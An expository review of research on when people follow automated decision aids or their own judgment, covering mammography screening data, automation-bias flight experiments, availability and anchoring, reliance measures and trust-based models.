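# Why people follow an automated aid or themselves: how easily each opinion comes to mind, and when that leads to the better source

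## Choosing between your own judgment and a machine's advice

An automated aid is a system that recommends an answer while a person makes the final decision. Some aids suggest diagnoses to doctors, while others recommend whether to approve a loan or predict which students will drop out. Anyone who uses an aid has two opinions to draw on, their own and the aid's, and these eventually conflict. Psychologists and computer scientists study when people resolve such conflicts by taking the aid's answer, when they keep their own, and how often they choose the better of the two.

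In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in a viewer with a built-in detection program between July 2021 and February 2023. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If she judged it unsuspicious but the program had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the region, and she had to accept or reject it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read in this viewer. The program rated 3,959 examinations highly suspicious and showed alerts for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

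No alert appeared in the other 1,726 highly suspicious examinations, because the program shows one only to a radiologist who has called the scan unsuspicious. When the radiologist and the program both classify a scan as suspicious, it goes forward for discussion whichever judgment the radiologist follows. The choice of source changes the outcome only when the two differ, as they did here in 2,233 examinations, fewer than one in a hundred. Radiologists accepted the program's advice in a little under half of these. When Eisemann and colleagues published, it was still unknown whether radiologists were right to keep to their own judgment in the remaining 1,156, because a missed cancer may come to light only years later.

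### Reliability and reliance

The reliability of a source, whether a person or an aid, is the share of cases in which its answer is correct. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice from an aid, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Over-reliance can be severe even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Because the experimenters chose the error rate and let the aid build up credibility first, the results show how much bad advice can sway trained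 readers, but are much weaker evidence of how often it does so in hospitals.

Both terms describe what a person does. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person may use an aid to save time without trusting it much. The two are related, but loosely. In an online experiment with 298 people, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.25 between how much people said they trusted an aid and how often their answers agreed with it (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one).

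How often people follow an aid is also different from how well they choose when to follow it, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes this distinction in its definition of reliance. Suppose a person and an aid disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions and the aid is right on 10 of them. If the person follows the aid 10 times, they follow it as often as it is right. But if those are the 10 times it is wrong, all 20 of the person's final answers are wrong.

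Studies differ on whether a person has over-relied on an aid when both start with the same wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used an older scheme that counts any wrong final answer matching wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten used a 2023 scheme that considers only cases where the person and the aid initially disagree, because otherwise the person doesn't have to choose between two answers. On a yes-or-no question, these disagreements can end in four ways.

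| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct reliance on the aid |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

### Who answers first

The table assumes that the person answers once before seeing the advice, which doesn't happen in every arrangement. In a human-first arrangement, the person answers, sees the advice, and may then revise. In an aid-first arrangement, the advice is already on the screen when the person starts to think.

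The German viewer contains both. Its alerts are human-first, but the program also tags the scans it rates least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone has opened them. It tagged 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group this way. Eisemann and colleagues expected the two features to act differently on automation bias, the tendency to adopt an aid's answer without checking it enough. They argue that holding the alert back until the radiologist has decided should limit the bias, while the "normal" tag may make good use of it by discouraging false alarms. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither tag nor alert. This difference doesn't by itself show that they relied on the tag, since the tagged scans were presumably easier to read, and they still found 20 cancers among those scans.

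### Availability and anchoring

Two ideas from 1970s psychology help explain why the order of opinions might matter. Both concern heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, someone might estimate the local divorce rate by recalling divorced acquaintances. This usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

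To show the failure, the two psychologists picked five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. People find words more easily by their first letter, so *king* and *kitchen* come to mind at once, while *bake* and *joke* take a moment. The experimenters asked 152 people which position was more common for each letter, and 105 wrongly chose the first position for most of the letters. The median guess was that twice as many words had the letter in first place as in third. For K, twice as many words actually have it in third place as in first. In another version of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

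People can apparently sense this ease before doing the work. In the same paper, participants saw nine letters and had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across 16 puzzles, the average guess correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words people produced.

Anchoring came to prominence a year later, in 1974, when Tversky and Kahneman used the name in *Judgment under Uncertainty* for estimates that stay too close to a starting value. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not help here either.

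People can anchor on their own unfinished thinking as well as on a number someone gives them. Given five seconds, students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 made a median estimate of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order made a median estimate of 512 (the answer is 40,320). Each group had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and gone on from there. Anchoring therefore favours whichever opinion came first, whether it was the person's or the aid's.

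Tversky and Kahneman proposed availability to explain how people judge frequencies and the likelihood of events, and anchoring to explain how they estimate quantities. They did not offer either idea as an account of whom people believe. Nobody in the letter experiment had an adviser, and the wheel was plainly not one. A radiologist looking at an alert has a different problem, because she already has two answers to the same question and must decide which is right. Ease of recall may also affect that decision, but the letter experiment cannot establish that it does.

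### Three measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the aid's advice. If a radiologist's final verdicts match the aid's on 85 of 100 scans, the rate is 85%. The rate is easy to calculate because it requires only the final answers and the advice, but it doesn't show how often the advice changed an answer. Suppose the radiologist had recorded her own verdicts before seeing the advice, and 80 of them already matched. She then switched to the aid's verdict on only five scans. A colleague whose first verdicts matched on 60 scans, and who switched on 25 of the other 40, would also have a rate of 85%.

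What separates these two readers is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person drops their first answer for the aid's. Hers is 5 out of 20, or 25%. His is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. As long as nobody abandons an answer that the aid shares, one equation connects the measures:

agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

where the match rate is the share of first answers that already agree with the aid.

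The experiment by Spillner and colleagues shows how much of the agreement can come from the match rate. Participants read the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, with an aid that was right on 11 of the 15. Those who answered before seeing the advice were initially right 67% of the time. If two sources are right 67% and 73% of the time and their errors are unrelated, then on a yes-or-no question both will be right in about 49% of cases and both wrong in about 9%. They will therefore match about 58% of the time without either influencing the other. Participants switched in 34.7% of disagreements. With these two figures, the equation gives an agreement rate between 72% and 73%. The observed rate was 73.3%, though it also includes participants who saw the advice before answering. By this rough estimate, most of the agreement would have occurred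 even if the aid had not influenced anyone.

Switch rates also need careful interpretation. The German figures give a rate of 48% (1,077 of 2,233), but they cover only conflicts in which the radiologist saw nothing suspicious and the program flagged the scan. Accepting an alert also committed the radiologist to fairly little, since it sent the scan to a conference of radiologists, and only 541 of the 1,077 accepted alerts led to the woman being recalled for further tests. The same radiologists might be much less willing to drop their own suspicion because a program classified the scan as normal.

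An aid-first design cannot yield a switch rate because it doesn't record what the person would have answered before seeing the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that without a measure of performance before the advice, reliance can't be distinguished from an outcome that would have happened anyway. A separate group working without the aid can show the average effect of the advice, but not which people changed their minds or on which cases. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect a first answer. However, committing to an answer may change how a person treats the advice, so a switch rate describes people who have already taken a position.

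For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They credit the measure to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and the aid's figure is 60%. If she settles on 45%, the weight is her 5-point move divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.25. Staying at 40% gives 0, and moving to 60% gives 1. Moving away from the advice, to 35%, gives −0.25. If the aid's figure were also 40%, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. A very small gap can also produce a weight above 1. With advice of 42% and a final answer of 46%, the weight is 3,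 and many researchers reduce such values to 1.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets, in which people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. For yes-or-no questions, this measure becomes the switch rate. If the answers are coded as 0 and 1, each disagreement has a weight of 1 if the person switches to the advised answer and 0 if not. Cases of initial agreement are excluded because the formula is undefined for them.

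There are four competing views on why people follow an automated aid or themselves, and whether they should. The first is that people follow whichever opinion comes to mind more easily, which is the aid's until they have thought for themselves and their own afterwards. The second is that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves, and follow the source they believe is more reliable. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, and a third view is that they are right to, because they know more of the reasons behind their own opinion. The fourth is that following the opinion that comes to mind more easily usually serves people well, because working out who is right in every conflict would take more time and attention than most decisions are worth.

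## The view that people follow the opinion that comes to mind most easily

The first of these views comes from van Maanen's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010). He wrote its fifth chapter with Kees van Dongen and Lisette de Koning. Van Dongen and van Maanen returned to the question in *A framework for explaining reliance on decision aids* (2013).

Psychologists had already explained over-reliance on aids as a way of saving mental effort. In the 2010 chapter, the three researchers argued that people may keep their own answers for the same reason. Adopting a recommendation usually takes less thought than working out an answer, and this shortcut is called the automation-reliance heuristic. Once someone has an answer, though, keeping it takes less thought than reconsidering it. This second shortcut is the self-reliance heuristic, which van Maanen calls the "self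 bias" or "self heuristic".

### How the order of opinions affects the choice

Suppose a doctor must decide whether an X-ray shows a broken wrist, and an aid has classified it as a fracture. If she sees the aid's answer before she examines the image, she can adopt it immediately. She would have to trace the bones herself to disagree, and nothing forces her to. She never recalls what she knows about fractures, so the aid's answer is the only one that comes to mind when she has to decide.

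Now suppose she examines the X-ray first and concludes that the wrist is intact. When the aid then reports a fracture, she can't follow it automatically, because she already has an answer and remembers what she saw. Accepting the advice would mean looking again and perhaps giving up a conclusion she has committed to. Van Maanen adds that people like to be consistent, tend to give conflicting information too little weight, and often settle for the first answer that is good enough, all of which favour the doctor's first answer.

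Ease of recall explains the automation-reliance heuristic better than the self-reliance heuristic. When the aid answers first, its opinion is the only one that exists, and the doctor decides whether to form another. When she answers first, both opinions exist and the aid's is on the screen in front of her, so it isn't obvious that her own is easier to bring to mind. If she keeps her opinion, it is more likely because she remembers her reasons for it or because changing her mind takes effort.

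Van Maanen expected people to fall back on their own first answer only when they trust themselves more than the aid. He measures this by relative trust, a person's estimate of their own reliability minus their estimate of the aid's. A doctor who thinks she is right 80% of the time and the aid 70% has a relative trust of 10 percentage points, so she should tend to keep her answer. If she thought she was right only 60% of the time, her relative trust would be −10 points and this tendency should disappear.

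Saving effort doesn't explain this exception by itself, since reconsidering takes work whichever source a person trusts. The doctor may find the work worthwhile because she doubts herself, or her trust in the aid may let her switch without reconsidering. Either way, perceived reliability helps determine which source she follows, as the main rival view proposes. The 2010 hypothesis includes no matching exception for the automation-reliance heuristic, so it leaves open whether someone who distrusts an aid will still copy it when its answer comes first.

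### An opinion and the reasons behind it

An opinion can be easy to bring to mind even when the reasons for it are hard to recall. The doctor can easily bring the aid's answer to mind because the word "fracture" is on her screen, but she can't see how the aid arrived at it. She can remember the reason for her own answer, which is that the bone looked smooth and unbroken.

Van Maanen takes this point from Yaniv and Kleinberger, who argued in 2000 that people underuse advice because they have direct access to the reasons for their own judgment but usually not to the adviser's. From this he predicts that people will rely on an aid less than their relative trust alone would imply, and that they will reject conflicting advice more often when the aid's reasoning seems less available and understandable than their own.

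Which opinion comes to mind more easily depends on whether the person or the aid answers first. But people who have thought about the question can think of their own reasons more easily than the aid's in either order, because they can't see how the aid reached its answer. A designer who wants people to draw on their own knowledge can delay the advice, while one who wants them to take the advice more seriously can show the reasoning behind it. Van Maanen recommends both.

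He also conflates reasoning that people can't understand with reasoning that isn't available to them. The doctor might understand in general how an aid detects fractures but not know why it flagged this wrist. Or the aid might highlight a patch of bone in red, which she would remember easily without understanding what was wrong with it.

### Availability and anchoring

The summary of the 2010 chapter attributes the expected effect of order to anchoring, but the chapter's main argument attributes it to availability. In a choice between sources, availability concerns which answer a person uses, and anchoring concerns how far they move from the answer they started with.

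Availability and anchoring can produce the same average estimate. Suppose 100 people each value a house at £200,000 and an aid then values it at £300,000. If 30 of them adopt the aid's figure and 70 keep their own, the average final estimate is £230,000. If all 100 move 30% of the way towards the aid's figure, the average is also £230,000. The average weight of advice is 0.3 in both cases, so researchers need the individual estimates to tell whether people chose one opinion or the other, as availability would suggest, or moved only part of the way from their starting value, as anchoring would suggest.

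When the options are fixed, a doctor can't choose an answer partway between her own and the aid's, so if she adjusts too little, she keeps her first answer. Anchoring may still affect her confidence. Suppose she is 80% sure that the wrist is intact, and the aid's warning should lower that to 40%. If she lowers it only to 60%, she still answers "intact", as she would have if she had ignored the warning.

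Both ideas favour whichever answer came first, so an experiment with fixed options can't separate them by changing the order alone. A delay might separate them, because an hour's interruption after the doctor's first answer could make her own opinion harder to recall without changing which opinion came first.

### Evidence from simulated flights

Most of van Maanen's evidence for the automation-reliance heuristic came from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't signal it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

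This definition includes a cause, which is that people use a shortcut instead of staying vigilant. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) define automation bias more broadly, as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, whatever the reason. Evidence of automation bias in this broader sense doesn't necessarily support the effort-saving explanation.

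The best-known experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes its design in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told everyone that the map and gauges were always accurate, and told the aided students that the aid sometimes failed.

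The aid did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the map or a gauge on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

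Skitka also reports that the students with the aid did better overall. Readers can work out from her averages where these students did better and where they did worse.

| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events on which it was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which it was wrong | 2.08 | About 6 (implied by the total) |
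| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Users gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6. The aid gave correct instructions in 88 of 100 events, which made it about as accurate as they were. The experiment shows that people pay less attention when an aid monitors events for them, but may still do better than they would alone.

Interviewed for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributed the errors mainly to people's liking for shortcuts. The article also describes other possible causes, such as people's tendency to work less hard in a group and to treat computers as authorities. The students' questionnaire answers were consistent with several of these causes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors (a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions), but so did those who believed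 that following it made them more accurate (0.44 and 0.59).

Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors (correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions), although Skitka's discussion describes the opposite relationship. The correlations could mean that distrust made students check the aid, or equally that students who checked caught more of its mistakes, and both could be true.

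### The engine-fire simulation

In an earlier and much smaller study, *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), 12 two-pilot airline crews flew a simulated airliner with one of three checklists. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one on which they confirmed every step by touching the screen, and four used an electronic one that automatically marked most completed steps.

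*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) analysed an emergency in this simulation, which *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes in more detail. Just after take-off, both engines lost power and an engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds. No other instrument indicated a fire. The right engine was producing very little thrust, so shutting down the left one was a mistake. One of the four crews with a paper checklist shut down an engine, as did two of the four crews who confirmed each step and three of the four with the automatic checklist. One of those three restarted it immediately.

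Later accounts often give these results as percentages. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), for example, reports that 75% of pilots made the error with an automated checklist and 25% with a traditional one. These figures represent three of four crews and one of four. If four of the eight crews would have made the mistake with either checklist, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the automatic group 24% of the time. The observer in the cockpit also gave the automatic crews the highest ratings for communication and decision making.

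The crews' conversations offer better support for the effort-saving explanation. Segal notes that Mosier found crews discussed fewer pieces of information as the checklist became more automatic. But every crew received the same fire warning, and only the amount of checking the checklist did for them varied, so the study can't show whether people prefer an aid's opinion to one they have already formed.

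### Failures to look

The same difficulty affects the 1999 experiment. When the aid was silent, it gave the students no instruction to follow, and a student who missed a gauge had usually not formed an opinion of their own either. The wrong instructions are harder to interpret, because a student who followed one may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias.

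To find out which was more common, Skitka gave people both pieces of information at once. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with the stated reliability of each source set at 50%, 80% or 90%. She scored a choice as 1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students generally followed the source with the higher stated reliability and had no significant preference when the two were equal. Similar experiments about a car and a nuclear power plant produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

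Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came from failing to check the gauges rather than from discounting them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the students answering the questionnaire had no joystick to distract them and could read each source's reliability on the page. In the car and nuclear scenarios, they also tended to favour whichever source recommended action. The wrong instructions in the simulator always called for action, while the gauges usually indicated that none was needed, so a preference for acting may explain some of the commission errors.

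Airline pilots also acted on a warning without the confirmation they said they needed. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a false message announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but afterwards they said that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. On reflection, they evidently trusted the message less than their actions implied.

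Reminders to check don't seem to help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the second person nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not affect how many unannounced events they missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives attention a central role in errors of this kind.

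A final answer that matches the aid's doesn't show whether the person thought about the question. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to distinguish people who treat an aid as an adviser from people who let it trigger their response. When spotting conflicts between aircraft, people were more accurate with the aid than without it if the aid was right, and made more errors if it was wrong. The model was needed because either way of using the aid could produce this pattern. Advice may not always save work. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025; a different van Maanen) found that people looking for fractures in X-rays took longer to respond when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm.

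The flight experiments therefore support the first half of the 2010 account, that people with an aid form no opinion of their own because relying on the aid takes less effort. They can't support the second half, because no participant answered before the aid did.

### Predictions that rival views would not make

If people follow the source they believe is more reliable, the order of opinions should matter only when it changes those beliefs. Suppose two people each think they are right 75% of the time and the aid is right 65% of the time, but one answers before seeing the advice and the other sees the advice first. If they only compare reliability, both should use their own judgment and agree with the aid equally often. On van Maanen's account, the person who sees the advice first should agree with it more often, because they may never have formed their own opinion. If both people thought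 the aid was more reliable, this gap should disappear.

A test must therefore compare people with similar relative trust. Answering first may also show people how often they are wrong, which could make them trust themselves less and hide the effect of order.

Van Maanen also expected people who feel responsible for the outcome to put in more effort. This should make them less likely to copy advice that comes before they answer, and more willing to abandon their own answer when conflicting advice comes after it. Someone who only compares reliability has no reason to respond to responsibility in opposite ways depending on which answer comes first. Time pressure should have the reverse effect, making people copy more when the aid answers first and stick to their own answer more when they do. The evidence on responsibility is mixed. The students who felt least responsible in the 1999 experiment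 made the most errors, but when Mosier and colleagues made airline pilots accountable for their performance, the pilots' performance did not change significantly.

Reasons also matter in the view that people are right to favour their own opinion, but there they have to be good reasons. If people follow the opinion that comes to mind most easily, a simple explanation should persuade them even when it contains no evidence that the aid is right. An experimenter could attach equally simple explanations to correct and incorrect advice, and include useful evidence only with the correct advice. People who respond to the quality of the reasons would follow the correct advice more often, while people who respond only to their ease would follow both equally.

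## The view that people follow the source they believe is more reliable

The main rival to the availability account comes from research on factory control. John Lee and Neville Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could run it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), they proposed that operators choose by weighing their trust in the controllers against their confidence in their own manual control.

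Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence as they worked. Together with each operator's bias, these ratings accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Because the figures include these biases, they don't show how much the comparison between trust and self-confidence explains by itself.

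A controller acts for the operator, while an aid only recommends, but in both cases a person picks the source that determines the outcome. Applied to advice, the theory predicts that people follow the aid when their relative trust is negative and themselves when it is positive. Their choice depends on the reliability they perceive. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a small body of research on aids that people can switch on or off. This research suggests that trust and self-confidence together affect that decision, while the aid's actual accuracy does not.

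In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their theory, people's beliefs about an aid shape how much they trust it, and trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it. The theory also allows that people may not use an aid they trust, because they have no time to turn it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

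### A threshold for changing sources

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned the theory into a mathematical model. After each trial, a person updates their belief about how well the aid performs, and their trust moves part of the way towards that belief:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief about the aid

Self-confidence follows the same rule. How quickly attitudes change depends on s, which Gao and Lee set at 0.5, so trust moves halfway each time. A person relying on the aid switches to their own judgment only when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than a threshold, which Gao and Lee set at 0.27. The person switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than the same threshold.

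Suppose an aid normally performs at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its user performs at 0.60 and knows it. A fault lowers the aid's performance to 0.20 for three trials, after which someone repairs it. If the user can see how well the aid did each time, and nothing random disturbs their attitudes, the model gives this sequence:

| Trial | Aid's performance | Trust after the trial | Relative trust | Source used next |
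|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.90 | −0.30 | Aid |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | +0.05 | Aid |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | +0.22 | Aid |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | +0.31 | Self |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.59 | +0.01 | Self |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 | Self |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.22 | Self |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.26 | Self |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.28 | Aid |

The user relies on the aid in all three trials in which it is faulty, then avoids it for the first five trials after the repair. All eight choices are wrong, even though the user sees every result and has an accurate view of their own ability. Trust that changes slowly and a threshold are enough to produce over-reliance followed by under-reliance.

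The user recovers here only because they can watch the aid while working without it, as an air traffic controller can watch a radar display without acting on it. Users can judge other machines, such as the automatic photocopier sorter in Gao and Lee's example, only by using them. The user's choice of source then determines what they learn, which in turn determines their next choice. In the model, a belief about an unobserved aid drifts back towards its starting value. If it closes one-fiftieth of the gap per trial, a rate Gao and Lee tried, the user who returned to the repaired aid after five trials would instead need more than 150.

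Distrust of medical advice can persist in the same way. A radiologist in the German study who distrusted the detection program would get little of the evidence that could change her mind, because it may take years to discover that an alert was wrongly rejected.

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people running a simulated juice plant, in which faults affected either automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across four conditions. This fit depended mostly on the threshold. Operators tended to spend either all or none of a trial in automatic control, and in the condition where the model did best, removing the threshold reduced the fit from 79% to 6%. When trust could change immediately, the fit was still 77%, so these data provide little evidence about whether attitudes change slowly. Gao and Lee also chose some of the model's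 settings to fit the data. Every trial began under automatic control, so operators always saw how it was performing, and the study did not test the prediction about unobserved aids.

### How wrong estimates produce poor choices

People who follow the source they believe is more reliable can still choose the worse one if their estimates are wrong. Suppose someone is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions but believes it is 80%, and correctly believes that an aid is right on 70%. Their relative trust is +10 percentage points when it should be −10. If their errors and the aid's are unrelated, they will disagree with the aid on about 46 questions in every 100, and the aid will be right on 28 of those. If they keep their own answer each time, they will get only 18 of the 46 right. Their inflated view of their own skill explains this choice as well as the self-reliance heuristic does.

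People can also misjudge how reliable the aid is. Dzindolet and colleagues are closely associated with the idea that people expect machines to be almost perfect, known as the perfect automation schema. This expectation should make people rely on the aid too much at first. Once the aid makes a mistake, they may rely on it too little, because the mistake is so surprising. Lee and See cite a 2002 study in which Dzindolet's team found that people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated ones.

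A strong reaction to one error can be reasonable. Suppose a person thinks an aid is equally likely to be right 99% of the time or 70% of the time, so its expected reliability is 84.5%. A correct answer is likely in both cases, so it should raise the estimate only to 87%. A wrong answer is 30 times as likely if the aid is right 70% of the time, so it should lower the estimate to 71%. An error can therefore change the estimate more than a success does, even if errors are no easier to remember.

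People sometimes abandon an aid that is still the better source, which this reasoning doesn't justify. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes experiments in which Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes made them less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, including in a task where the human forecasters' error was nearly twice the algorithm's.

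Evidence that high expectations cause these reactions is less consistent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated warehouse task in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. People told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% judged it more accurately. If disappointment were the main cause of underestimation, the group with the highest expectations should have underestimated the aid most. Perhaps the aid's errors lowered everyone's estimate, and the group told 90% started high enough to end up near the true figure.

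Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet's and Madhavan's teams suggesting that an aid's failures damage trust more on easy tasks, because people notice them more. This could mislead someone whose aid misses obvious cases but does better than they do on difficult ones.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied people's estimates of their own performance. They gave 249 people logic questions, each with four possible answers. Participants answered, saw advice that was right on four of every six questions, and could then change their answer. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

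| Estimate of own score | Switch rate | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

People who overestimated their scores switched less often, as the reliability view predicts. But He and colleagues compared the estimates with scores achieved after the advice, so rejecting good advice could turn an accurate estimate into an inflated one. For example, two equally confident people might each get two questions right before the advice and estimate their final score at four. If one accepts two correct suggestions, that person scores four and counts as accurate. If the other rejects them, that person scores two and counts as overconfident.

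Some participants then had a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the correct answers. Among those whose first estimates were wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. If self-assessment controls reliance, people who had overestimated themselves should now have switched more often, but their rate rose only from 31% to 36%, not a significant change. Those who had underestimated themselves switched about as often as before, but their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Some of this fall would probably have occurred without the tutorial, because He and colleagues had grouped people partly by unusually good or bad scores, which tend to move closer to the average on a second test. The tutorial also showed the aid making mistakes, so it may have lowered trust in the aid as well as self-confidence.

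### Evidence from shapes and X-rays

Zhang and colleagues varied an aid's actual reliability. In each of two experiments, 36 students decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were easy to classify and others were hard. On some trials, an avatar above the shape suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82% of the time and another 50%. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial.

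In the first experiment, each aid had a separate session of 400 trials. Participants were more accurate when the reliable aid was right than when it was wrong, but the unreliable aid's suggestions made no significant difference. They had apparently learned which aid to ignore. In the second experiment, the two aids and the unaided trials appeared in random order. Correct suggestions still improved accuracy and wrong ones reduced it, but the researchers did not report that the size of these effects differed between the aids. People seem to need a clear record of each source to compare their reliability, and such a record is hard to build when the source changes often.

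Participants also followed advice more closely when they had reason to doubt themselves. In the first experiment, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice on hard shapes, and 4 points higher on easy ones. This fits the view that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves, although the researchers didn't measure either. The analysis may also understate reliance, because the researchers excluded four people who were wrong more than half the time on hard shapes when the reliable aid misled them. They took this as a sign of inattention, but someone who simply followed the aid would produce the same pattern.

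In the second experiment, people answered fastest without an aid. This is evidence against the idea that they followed advice in this task to save effort, though glancing at a shape takes so little effort that an aid could hardly reduce it.

The X-ray experiments by van Maanen and colleagues (not the van Maanen of the 2010 thesis) show that people can treat an aid differently without rating it as less reliable. The researchers analysed data from 46 people in each of two experiments. Participants saw each image with advice that the bone was or was not fractured, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In one block, the advice supposedly came from AI. In the other, it supposedly came from people, who were fellow participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

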